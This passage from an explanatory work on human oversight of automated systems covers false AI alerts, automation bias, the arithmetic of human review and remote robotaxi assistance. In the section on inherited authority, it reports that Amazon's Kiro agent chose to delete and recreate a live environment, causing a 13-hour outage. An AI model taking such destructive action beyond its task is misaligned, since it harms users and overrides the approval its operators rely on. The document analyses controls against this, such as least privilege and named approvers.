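Allen and three other students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. Their claims go further than the Inspector General's findings, and no court has ruled on them. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026), a press release from the students' lawyers, alleges that the alert put the probability of a gun at 90% and that school officials knew the system regularly produced false alerts. The students also allege that Omnilert's reviewers missed the mistake and that the principal forwarded a screenshot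 of the original alert without checking whether it was still active. According to the complaint, quoted in Griffith's *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (2026), officials used the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". The district published a protocol eight days after the incident, so part of the dispute will probably be over whether the people who needed it knew it beforehand.

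Of the six vulnerabilities, "uncommunicated" fits best. The principal's copy of the alert was for awareness only, and the district couldn't show that it had taught principals this. The decision whether to involve the police was also duplicated in practice, since School Safety and the principal each made it and reached opposite answers. The duty to make sure that the other recipients have seen a cancellation seems to have been unassigned, because the protocol, as the district describes it, only requires staff to send the cancellation out. The precinct still sent officers, even though one of the people who cancelled the alert worked with the police department. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone was overloaded.

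Fixing all three of these problems could still leave the imbalance of authority in place. School Safety had the authority to cancel an alert, but the cancellation applied only inside the Omnilert system, and the armed response began with a phone call outside it. Any recipient of an alert could start a response this way, while the officials who had judged the alert false had no reliable way to stop one.

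Sending each alert to more people makes this worse. Suppose that 15 people receive each alert, and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing a cancellation and calling the police, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them calls is 1 − 0.999¹⁵, or about 1.5%, so 2,000 cancelled alerts would lead to about 30 unnecessary police responses. (These numbers are invented, but the district's staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police.) Extra recipients can also help, because one of them might recognise a real gun that the reviewers had dismissed. But a principal looking at the same image on a phone adds little, like a second gauge of the same model in the flooded town, whereas a coach standing next to the benches could have seen immediately whether there was a gun.

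Anyone who believes there is a gunman at a school should be able to call the police without asking permission, so taking that ability away from the principal would be a bad remedy. *Omnilert*, a web page about the case by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, offers a better one. It recommends that cancellations go automatically into the police dispatch system, that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending officers, and that officers know when a call began with an AI alert. Nearly every call would then have to pass through the check. The check needn't take long, and at Kenwood the cancellation was already 11 minutes old when the principal raised the alarm.

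The same page recommends that designated reviewers agree before anybody overrides a cancellation. This is riskier because, if the reviewers have wrongly dismissed a real gun, anyone who notices the mistake must persuade those same reviewers before acting.

### Authority that an agent inherits

The principal's authority was informal and came from holding that position and having a phone. In a computer system, authority takes the form of permissions, which define the actions an account can perform. An AI agent often runs under the account of the employee who started it, so it can do whatever that employee can do in the system.

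Employers tend to give experienced staff broad permissions, partly because they trust them to leave most of those permissions unused. An engineer who can delete a live system knows that she should talk to somebody first. In Baxter and Sommerville's definition, that expectation belongs to the norms within which an agent carries out its duty, but it does not appear in the list of permissions. An artificial agent that inherits her account can also delete the system, but may not have learned to ask first.

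In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services, let the company's AI coding agent, Kiro, make changes to Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they are spending. The service was then interrupted in one region, in mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing people familiar with the matter, that Kiro had chosen to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. No lives depended on Cost Explorer, but the same arrangement in an ambulance service could put lives at risk.

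Amazon publicly disputed the newspaper's account of the cause. It attributed the interruption to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The company had told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. According to the Financial Times, Amazon treated the agent as an extension of its operator, with the same permissions, and the engineers did not need the second person's approval that would normally be required. Amazon said it had since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

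Amazon's diagnosis of "user error" is rather incomplete, although the company is right that the permissions were at fault and that a person could have done the same damage with them. An employee can have excess permissions for years without causing harm because they have no wish to use them. Those permissions become more dangerous when the account passes to an agent that may try any permitted action as a solution, and can carry it out before a colleague notices.

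The standard remedy is much older than AI agents. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, under which a program should have only the privileges that its job requires. Let P be the set of actions that the employee may perform, and T the set that the task needs. An agent that inherits the employee's account holds all of P, when it should hold only

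P ∩ T,

the actions that are in both sets. If the December job required Kiro only to edit some settings and restart a program, then an account limited to those actions would have blocked the deletion. The agent would have returned an error, and an engineer would have had to look into it.

Nobody knows in advance exactly what a task will require, especially in repair work, where part of the job is finding out what needs to be done. Some repairs require somebody to delete and rebuild a system. If the agent's permissions are too narrow, it keeps stopping, and a busy engineer will be tempted to give it full access to her account.

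A named approver helps with those. Saltzer and Schroeder also pointed out that a lock with two keys is more robust than a lock with one, because no single mistake can open it. Under such a rule, the agent could have proposed deleting the environment but couldn't have done it until a specific second engineer agreed. She would have read that the agent wanted to delete a live environment before the service went down, and could have asked whether there was a less destructive repair.

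The approver should be a particular person because a request to a whole team can easily go unassigned. She needs a deputy, or the arrangement is fragile, and she mustn't receive so many requests that she approves them unread. ("Checking what the machine produces" covers how well people check a machine's proposals.) The system also has to enforce her refusal on every route to the same action. If the agent can delete the environment through another account, her refusal will have no more effect than the cancellation at Kenwood did.

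Approval takes time, which matters more in an emergency service than in a billing tool. Suppose a dispatch agent runs under a supervisor's account. It needs to assign crews, but it has probably also inherited the power to take an ambulance station offline or replace the map that every crew uses. A sensible design would let the agent assign crews without approval, because a patient in cardiac arrest can't wait two minutes for a signature. The agent would need the supervisor's approval to replace the map, because that can wait and a wrong map could send every crew to the wrong place. It would have no permission to take a station offline, because its job doesn't require it.

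## Checking what the machine produces

An engineer who must approve an agent's request to delete a live system protects that system only if she can tell a bad request from a good one. Many organisations depend on similar reviewers, such as a radiologist who confirms a suggested reading or an analyst who signs a report that a language model drafted. Whether a reviewer makes the system more robust depends on how many of the machine's errors she catches and how many of its correct outputs she overrides.

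### Four steps to a correction

To correct an error, a reviewer has to notice that an output needs checking, find evidence that doesn't come from the machine, judge whether the output is wrong, and override it.

People can miss an error without feeling that they have neglected anything, because a wrong output often looks exactly like a right one. The display on the Royal Majesty showed the ship on its planned track, and nothing prompted the officers to doubt it.

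A suspicious reviewer needs something to compare the output with. If all she has is the machine's summary, she can only reread it. People are also more likely to defer to a machine when its output is harder to corroborate, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education.

To judge a machine's output, a person needs skill at the particular case. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a pathology experiment in which an AI assistant improved readers' overall performance but led them to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases.

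Overriding a machine's output takes authority and time, and the override has to reach everyone who might act on the original output. At Kenwood High School, the reviewers judged the alert correctly within two minutes, but the police came anyway. In 1983, a computerised system warned of an American missile launch, and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, correctly believed that it was a false alarm and didn't alert his superiors.

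A reviewer corrects an error only if she succeeds at every step, so the probabilities of success multiply. If she succeeds at each of the four steps nine times in ten, given that she got through the one before, she will correct 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, of the machine's errors. If she notices only half of the outputs that need checking, she can't correct more than half of the errors, however good her judgement is.

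### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four anonymous sources. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were in the air, when officials looked at the report more closely, found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation. One source said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

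According to CNN's account, relayed in Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

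The published accounts also don't explain why officials took a second look. It may have been a routine step before any boarding, in which case the military had a working check that came dangerously late, or it may have been luck that somebody was curious enough to look again.

The report's formatting may have done as much damage as the chatbot's mistake. Schuler (2026) points out in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. A commander who reads such reports every day had no special reason to question this one. A rough note that began "the chatbot thinks" would probably have prompted somebody to ask for the manifest. Officials evidently had enough evidence within reach, since they found the mistake once they looked, but for most of the episode they failed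 to notice that the report needed checking.

A report could mark every claim that came from a chatbot and attach its source document. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the military has no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when it identifies and selects targets.

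In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026), Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, says that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She says AI makes it much easier to be confident and harder to see the source. Keating calls the analyst's reliance on a chatbot's answer a textbook example of automation bias. That's plausible, but nobody has reported whether the analyst tried to check the answer or had any information that contradicted it.

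### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. It can cause an error of commission, in which a doctor follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, or an error of omission, in which she fails to act because the machine didn't prompt her. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* draws this distinction for clinicians. The distinction also applies to the officers on the bridge of the Royal Majesty, who made an error of omission that lasted more than a day.

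Complacency is a lack of attention. The reviewer checks less because the machine has usually been right, and nobody can see the change while the machine stays right. Complacency often occurs together with automation bias, the tendency to defer to the machine, but a person can study a case carefully and still defer.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, says the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias comes from a study of 27 radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. For each one they saw a suggested rating, which they believed came from a new AI product but which the experimenters had written. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

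| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. The table doesn't show how they would have done with no suggestion, so the drop in accuracy combines the loss of good advice with the harm of bad advice. The results are also a poor guide to practice if a hospital's system makes far fewer mistakes than the 12 in 40 tested here.

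*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that, in an experiment with 223 healthcare professionals, correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely (presumably in terms of odds), and incorrect advice made accuracy significantly lower than with no advice.

Language models can have the same effect on doctors who know about the danger. In the 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers randomly assigned physicians with training in AI to receive either error-free advice or advice that included mistakes. The trial used ChatGPT-4o, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?*. The physicians showed significant automation bias even though they didn't have to look at the advice. In that respect, the result is more worrying than the mammogram result.

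The opposite fault is leaving good advice unused, which researchers call disuse. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomised 50 physicians to work through up to six written cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76% for physicians with the model and 74% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Physicians who had the model gained little of that advantage. Some may have rejected good advice, and others may have asked the model poor questions.

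Disuse may be more common than automation bias, though automation bias gets most of the attention. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review by Hemmer and colleagues that found too little reliance on AI more often than too much. Training staff to distrust the machine can therefore make things worse.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a machine produces N outputs, of which a share e is wrong. A reviewer catches a share d of the errors and puts them right. She also overrides a share f of the correct outputs, and so makes them wrong. After her review, the number of errors is

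N × [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f].

Without her it would be N × e. Review therefore lowers the number of errors only if

e·d > (1 − e)·f.

A reviewer can add more errors than she removes, even if she catches most of the machine's errors and rarely overrides a correct output. For example, a machine might produce 1,000 outputs, 10 of them wrong. If the reviewer corrects 7 of the 10 but wrongly overrides 3% of the other 990, she leaves 3 errors in place and adds about 30, so the total rises from 10 to about 33.

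Only 7 of her 37 or so overrides were right. The inequality holds exactly when more than half of all overrides are right. An organisation can test this by following up the overrides, without knowing how many errors the machine makes.

The same reviewer would have been valuable beside a worse machine.

| Machine's errors in 1,000 outputs | Errors she catches | Correct outputs she spoils | Errors after review |
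|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 27 | 57 |
| 41 | 29 | 29 | 41 |
| 10 | 7 | 30 | 33 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 30 | 30 |

With these values of d and f, her review does more good than harm only if the machine is wrong more than about 4% of the time. If engineers reduce the machine's errors from 100 to 10 and she keeps reviewing its work just as accurately as before, her review will do more harm than good.

Time pressure can also make a reviewer's own judgement worse. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) considers a person who is right 60% of the time alone and has an aid that is right 70% of the time. If she studies the advice and then rejects it, she has less time left for the problem, and her accuracy falls to 40%. If she can't tell the aid's good advice from its bad advice and accepts a share p of it at random, she will be right with probability 0.7p + 0.4(1 − p),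 so she has to accept two-thirds of the advice to do as well as she would without the aid.

### When errors have different costs

Counting errors treats them all as equally bad, and in critical functions they rarely are. Let M be the cost of a machine error that gets through and W the cost of a wrong override. Ignoring the reviewer's pay, review is worthwhile if

e·d·M > (1 − e)·f·W.

Suppose that the 1,000 outputs are emergency calls that dispatch software has marked as not urgent, and that 10 of the callers are in fact in danger. The reviewer upgrades 7 of these, and also sends about 30 ambulances to people who don't need one. She has more than tripled the number of errors. But if missing an emergency is 100 times as bad as a needless trip, the total cost falls from 1,000 units to about 330. Review pays here as long as a missed emergency is more than about 4.2 times as bad as a needless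 trip. (This assumes that the service has ambulances to spare. If it doesn't, some of the 30 trips will delay help for somebody else, and W goes up.)

Conversely, a reviewer can reduce the number of errors but increase the total harm. Suppose that a flood agency's software issues 1,000 warnings, of which 100 are false alarms. The reviewer cancels 70 of the false alarms and, by mistake, 27 of the 900 real warnings. The number of errors falls from 100 to 57. But if cancelling a real warning is ten times as harmful as issuing a false alarm, the total harm rises from 100 units to 300, which the agency would miss if it judged her only by her accuracy.

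### Why rare errors get through

A reviewer can respond to a good machine by overriding it only when she is very sure. This reduces the harm she does, but she also catches fewer errors. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of spotting something against a noisy background, gives a rough estimate of how many more errors she misses.

Assume that each output looks more or less suspicious to her, and that errors look more suspicious on average, but with some overlap. Let s be the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors while overriding 3% of correct outputs has an s of about 2.4. If all errors cost the same, she makes the fewest mistakes by overriding whenever an output's suspiciousness, measured from the average correct output, exceeds

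s/2 + ln[(1 − e)/e] / s.

The second term grows as errors become rarer. At 10 errors in 1,000, the best threshold is so strict that she catches only two or three of the ten and spoils about one correct output. Eight or nine errors remain, so even if she uses her skill perfectly, she hardly improves on the machine alone.

If a missed error is again 100 times as bad as a wrong override, the threshold moves back, and the same reviewer should catch nearly nine of the ten errors and accept about 115 wrong overrides. A service that wants her to catch rare, dangerous errors has to tolerate many wrong overrides, and it should say so before anyone reprimands her for them.

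Real reviewers also get tired and bored, which the formula leaves out. Somebody who has checked 99 correct outputs in a row may come to see checking as a waste of time. Defense One (2026) describes research at the Wharton business school in which people using language models spent less and less time examining the results, a pattern the researchers call "cognitive surrender". Airport security services partly address this problem by projecting images of fictitious weapons into the scans of some bags, which gives screeners something to find and lets the service measure d.

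### Are two better than the better one?

Review will help when the inequality holds, but d and f have to come from experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 measured effects from 106 experiments, dated January 2020 to June 2023, that each tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper expressed the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

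On average, people with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The second comparison is the relevant one for a hospital that has to choose between a doctor, a program and both.

The average covers two opposite results. The combination beat both people and the AI by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

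| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together | Errors per 100 that people removed or added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 4 added |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 17 removed |

In over 95% of these human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgment. The participants who judged hotel reviews were only 55% accurate. They could barely tell a fake review from a real one, so they had little basis for deciding when the AI was wrong.

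Similarly, *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) finds, using a mathematical model, that a person and an aid gain most from working together when they are about equally good at telling cases apart. When one is much better, small errors in how much the person trusts the aid can make the pair perform worse than the better one alone.

These results apply mainly to decisions, which made up about 85% of the effects. In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did slightly better than the better of the two alone, but that gain could be due to chance. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss also disappears in the experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone, which might have meant that the problem was fading.

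Newer evidence suggests that the same pattern holds for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, gathered 420 papers on it, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 effects, because most experimenters never tested the AI alone.

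AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for this synthesis, so people had to check it too. The researchers audited 30 papers at each of three stages, which they describe as a sanity check, and had an agent built on a different family of models check a larger sample. The results closely match those from 2024, which people compiled by hand, and this is somewhat reassuring.

These results don't make human review pointless, because the experiments mostly measure average accuracy on the kinds of cases that researchers thought to include. A reviewer in a critical function is there partly for unusual cases, such as when a gauge goes out of range. But people won't necessarily do well on those cases. *Confirmation bias* describes a 2021 test in which Liu and colleagues gave human-AI teams three difficult tasks, using examples unlike those the AI had learned from. The teams still didn't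 beat the AI alone.

### Which remedies help

Explanations are the most popular remedy, but the evidence on them conflicts. The 2024 meta-analysis found they made no significant difference. In the 2026 synthesis, people improved more over working alone when the AI gave explanations. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that written explanations made non-experts more accurate overall in experiments on detecting disinformation, but also led them to trust the AI blindly when it was wrong.

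Counting missed errors and wrong overrides separately can reconcile these findings. A persuasive explanation makes people accept more of the machine's output, both right and wrong. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs, 10 of them wrong. Without explanations, she catches 7 of the errors and wrongly overrides 3% of the correct outputs. With explanations, she catches only 4 but wrongly overrides just 1%. The total falls from about 33 errors to 16, an excellent result in an experiment that measures average accuracy. But the number of machine errors that get through doubles from 3 to 6, and if those are the errors that kill people, the explanations have made the service more dangerous.

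Confidence scores have a weaker record. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect, and *Human-AI Complementarity* concludes that numerical scores don't reliably help people match their trust to the AI's ability. At best, a score can direct the reviewer's attention to doubtful cases. It can't help her catch an error that the machine has scored highly, and may even lead her to skip it.

Having reviewers decide before they see the machine's advice has better support. *Human-AI Complementarity* lists this among the measures that can reduce over-reliance, because the reviewer has to think about the case first. She also has a recorded opinion to compare with the machine's, so she can recognise from a disagreement that the case needs a check. This addresses the first of the four steps, which explanations and training in judgement mostly do not. A milder version lets people request advice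 when they want it. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, cites an experiment in which people who asked for the AI's help were less susceptible to misleading advice than people who received it unasked.

The recorded first answers also let an organisation measure both faults separately. A low rate of changing her answer in cases where the reviewer was wrong at first and the machine was right indicates disuse. A low rate of keeping her answer in cases where she was right and the machine was wrong indicates automation bias.

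Reviewers who form their own opinion before seeing the machine's need more time, because they have to do the whole job without help. A hospital might accept the delay for a sample of scans or for the most dangerous diagnoses, but a dispatcher with a caller on the line often can't. A reviewer who is much worse at the task than the machine also gains little from forming an opinion that she ought to abandon.

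Training has mixed results, and its content seems to matter. General education about AI didn't protect the physicians in the 2025 trial. In Liu's reanalysis of a tutorial in logical reasoning, people became better at assessing their own performance but no better at the task when the AI was unreliable. ("Designing and testing the whole system" covers such stress tests.) But *Human-AI Complementarity* cites evidence that teams do better after training on the specific strengths and weaknesses of the person and the AI. For example, a radiologist who knows that her system misreads scans of patients with implants knows which scans to check. If she knew only that AI makes mistakes, she would have to be suspicious of every scan, and would probably soon stop being suspicious at all.

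Warnings also don't always stop people from following an AI's errors. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that a warning reduced the bias people picked up from an AI that consistently misclassified one kind of tissue sample. But *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes chest X-ray experiments in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect advice even after being told that the system was unreliable.

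Changing who does what may help more than any of these. In the 2026 synthesis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, although the comparison can't show that this caused the improvement. People and AI systems can also answer separately and have their answers pooled, so that no single reviewer has to decide whether to override. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases, in which mixed groups were more accurate than either doctors or AI systems alone. The mixed groups did better because doctors and machines tended to make different mistakes. Pooling loses much of its value when the mistakes are the same ("Errors that people and machines share").

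## Supervising many machines from a distance

In remote assistance, a machine sends a request for help to a person elsewhere when it has low confidence in what to do. On an ordinary day, a few dozen people can support thousands of driverless taxis this way. These helpers are less able to slow down for a difficult case than a radiologist who checks a program's readings one at a time, because the next taxi may already be waiting in the road. When too many taxis need help at once, they can block the streets, and sometimes an ambulance.

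### From question to answer

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven American companies how they use remote assistance. Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, lets its staff advise a truck but not drive it. A truck that gets no reply should find its own way to safety, for instance by pulling off the freeway, according to Interiano (2026), in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, gave a fuller account in its own letter to Markey. It describes a loop:

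1. The driving software meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle in its lane, and sends a question to a pool of helpers.
2. The system assigns the question to a free helper with a certificate for that type of request.
3. The software stays in control of the vehicle and keeps working on the problem. In the vast majority of cases it finds an answer before the helper does.
4. Otherwise the helper replies, for example by suggesting a path around the obstacle.
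5. The software checks the reply against current conditions, then follows it, delays it or rejects it.
6. The helper goes back to the pool.

The exchange takes seconds on average. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a vehicle and a helper in the United States, and 250 milliseconds if the helper is abroad. Helpers don't watch particular vehicles, so they start every case with no situation awareness and have to build it in those few seconds. Tesla's staff can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's report on the inquiry. Delay matters more in remote driving because the person is steering by a slightly outdated picture.

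A vehicle waits in a fallback state that engineers call a "minimal risk condition", which it usually reaches by slowing down, pulling over and stopping. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Stopping Fails* that this reduces the risk of a collision but can still leave the vehicle in someone's way. In 2023 about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time and blocked narrow streets in San Francisco's North Beach. In 2026 another robotaxi stopped near a fatal shooting in Austin, Texas, and obstructed an ambulance.

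Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who helps to shape the industry's definitions, wants a minimum standard for what counts as a proper fallback state. His *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* argues that a car deserves the label "level 4", meaning that it needs no human driver within its permitted area, if it keeps moving safely or reaches such a state while it waits for help. If it just pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't, "level 3", meaning that it depends on a person to take over, would arguably be more accurate.

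### How many machines can one person serve?

Robotics researchers call this number the fan-out. Let NT be the neglect time, which is how long a machine can work before its performance drops too far, and IT the interaction time, which is how long a person needs to put it right. Then

FO = NT/IT + 1.

If a robot works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, one person can serve ten robots, helping one while the other nine work. In *FleetScape* (2026), a study of drone pilots, each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Taking manual control took about 38 seconds, including five for the pilot to grasp the situation. If every interaction took that long, one pilot could serve about seven drones.

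The formula assumes that the machines need help in perfect rotation. In practice, two of them need it together and one has to wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore add the waiting time, WT, to the time each interaction takes:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1.

With an average wait of two minutes, the person who could serve ten robots can serve only 9/(1 + 2) + 1 = 4. Machines wait partly because the operator is busy with others, and partly because the operator has lost situation awareness and hasn't noticed that they need help. Cummings and Mitchell measured both kinds of wait in a simulation in which one person supervised four military drones. Including the waits cut the predicted fan-out by up to 67%, mostly because of problems that operators hadn't noticed. Even with a highly automated system that needed a person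 only for exceptions, the prediction fell by 36%. Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time.

Perkins (2025) argues in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* that neglect time conflates how long a robot can manage alone with how long a person leaves it alone. Better robots help less than expected if the operator keeps checking them. Perkins's new model separates the two times and predicted fan-out more accurately in three experiments. A person who commands robots in groups can handle more of them, but is less able to see and direct each one.

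Waymo's arrangement should mostly prevent a vehicle that needs help from going unnoticed, because the vehicle requests help itself and software assigns a person to respond. Vehicles may still have to wait in a queue for that person.

### The load on a team

For a pool of helpers, the useful number is the load, the share of their time that requests take up. Let N be the number of machines, r the requests each one sends per hour, s the handling time in hours and c the number of helpers. The load is

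ρ = N·r·s/c.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 3,000 vehicles and about 70 helpers on duty at any time. Suppose, using invented figures, that each vehicle sends one request per hour and each request takes a helper one minute. The helpers would then receive 3,000 requests per hour and could handle 70 × 60 = 4,200, so they would be busy 71% of the time.

This load is comfortable if requests arrive independently. A single helper at 71% load would keep 71% of callers waiting. In a pool of 70 at the same load, someone is nearly always free, and by Erlang's formula, the standard one for queues of independent calls, only about one request in 200 would have to wait. Pooling is the main reason so few people can support so many vehicles.

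If requests double to 6,000 per hour, the load is 143% and the queue grows by 1,800 requests per hour. After half an hour, about 900 requests are waiting, and a new request will wait about 13 minutes.

That assumes stalled vehicles keep sending new requests. If a vehicle sends nothing more until it gets its answer, the queue reaches only about 525 after half an hour and levels off at around 830. But it levels off only because 900 of the 3,000 vehicles, including 70 getting help, are standing still and sending no new requests. The queue could also grow faster than the simple calculation suggests, because stalled cars may make other cars ask for help. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in San Francisco.

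This kind of trouble doesn't show up in averages. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on training robots, estimates that ten of its robots would occupy one operator for between 9% and 31% of the time, depending on the task, and warns that such averages don't limit simultaneous alerts or waiting times. If 800 of the vehicles in the example each sent one extra request at the same moment, the helpers, who have spare capacity for 20 requests per minute, would need 40 minutes to clear the backlog. The average load for the whole day would rise only from 71% to 72%.

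Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, use queueing theory to study a support centre where one vehicle's request creates a batch of tasks, because software simulates several possible futures and sends each to a different helper. They conclude that remote support would need far fewer people than a safety driver in every car. Each batch in their model comes from a single vehicle, and staffing is harder when one event makes hundreds of vehicles request help at once.

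Nobody outside the companies can calculate the helpers' real workload, because all seven refused to tell the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey how often their vehicles ask for help. Waymo wrote that the rate is a trade secret and reveals little about how well its cars drive, because the cars resolve most questions themselves. That fairly answers anyone who treats every request as a software failure, but a city still needs the rate, preferably for the worst hour of the year, to judge whether 70 helpers are enough.

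### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote helper. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in these requests. A backlog formed, and some cars waited for answers on streets that were already jammed.

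Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that Waymo's cars made nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. A company spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., so some must have stopped more than once. Some news reports mistakenly gave the number of stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo had earlier refused to disclose the number of stops, calling it a trade secret, and a judge reprimanded the company for refusing.

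The city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie got through almost immediately by contacting executives. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Waymo told KQED that its roadside crews or tow trucks had retrieved cars 62 times and that first responders had moved two more (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026).

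At a City Hall hearing in March 2026, Waymo's director of product management, Chinmay Jain, said the cars had coped with the early part of the blackout. Requests built up as the outage continued into the evening. The power company's estimates of when electricity would return proved too optimistic, and Waymo eventually suspended its service. It had waited because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. A Waymo manager, Sam Cooper, took "full responsibility" for the poor communication with the city.

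Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it was first deploying its cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. Asking a person at a dark junction causes little delay with a few dozen cars, but with hundreds, cars that could probably have crossed safely had to wait in the road for permission. Waymo said the surge in requests also slowed answers on its hotline. The city then had trouble reaching the company when it needed to tell it which cars to move first.

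Changing any term in ρ = N·r·s/c can lower ρ, and Waymo has worked mainly on r, the rate of requests. It can now notify the whole fleet of a regional outage, so that cars at dark signals needn't send requests for help. This is probably the most effective change, because it removes requests instead of answering them faster. However, it addresses only a cause that engineers have already seen, and a mistaken message would reach every car at once (a common-mode failure, discussed in "Errors that people and machines share").

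Waymo also says it has improved its staffing for major incidents, which would raise c, but Cooper gave no numbers. In the invented example, Waymo would need 150 helpers to keep pace if requests tripled. Zoox, another robotaxi company, can reduce N. According to its letter to Markey, it monitors how busy its helpers are and, if necessary, makes fewer taxis available, brings in more staff or transfers work to another centre. Cutting s is riskier, because a helper who hurries may answer wrongly.

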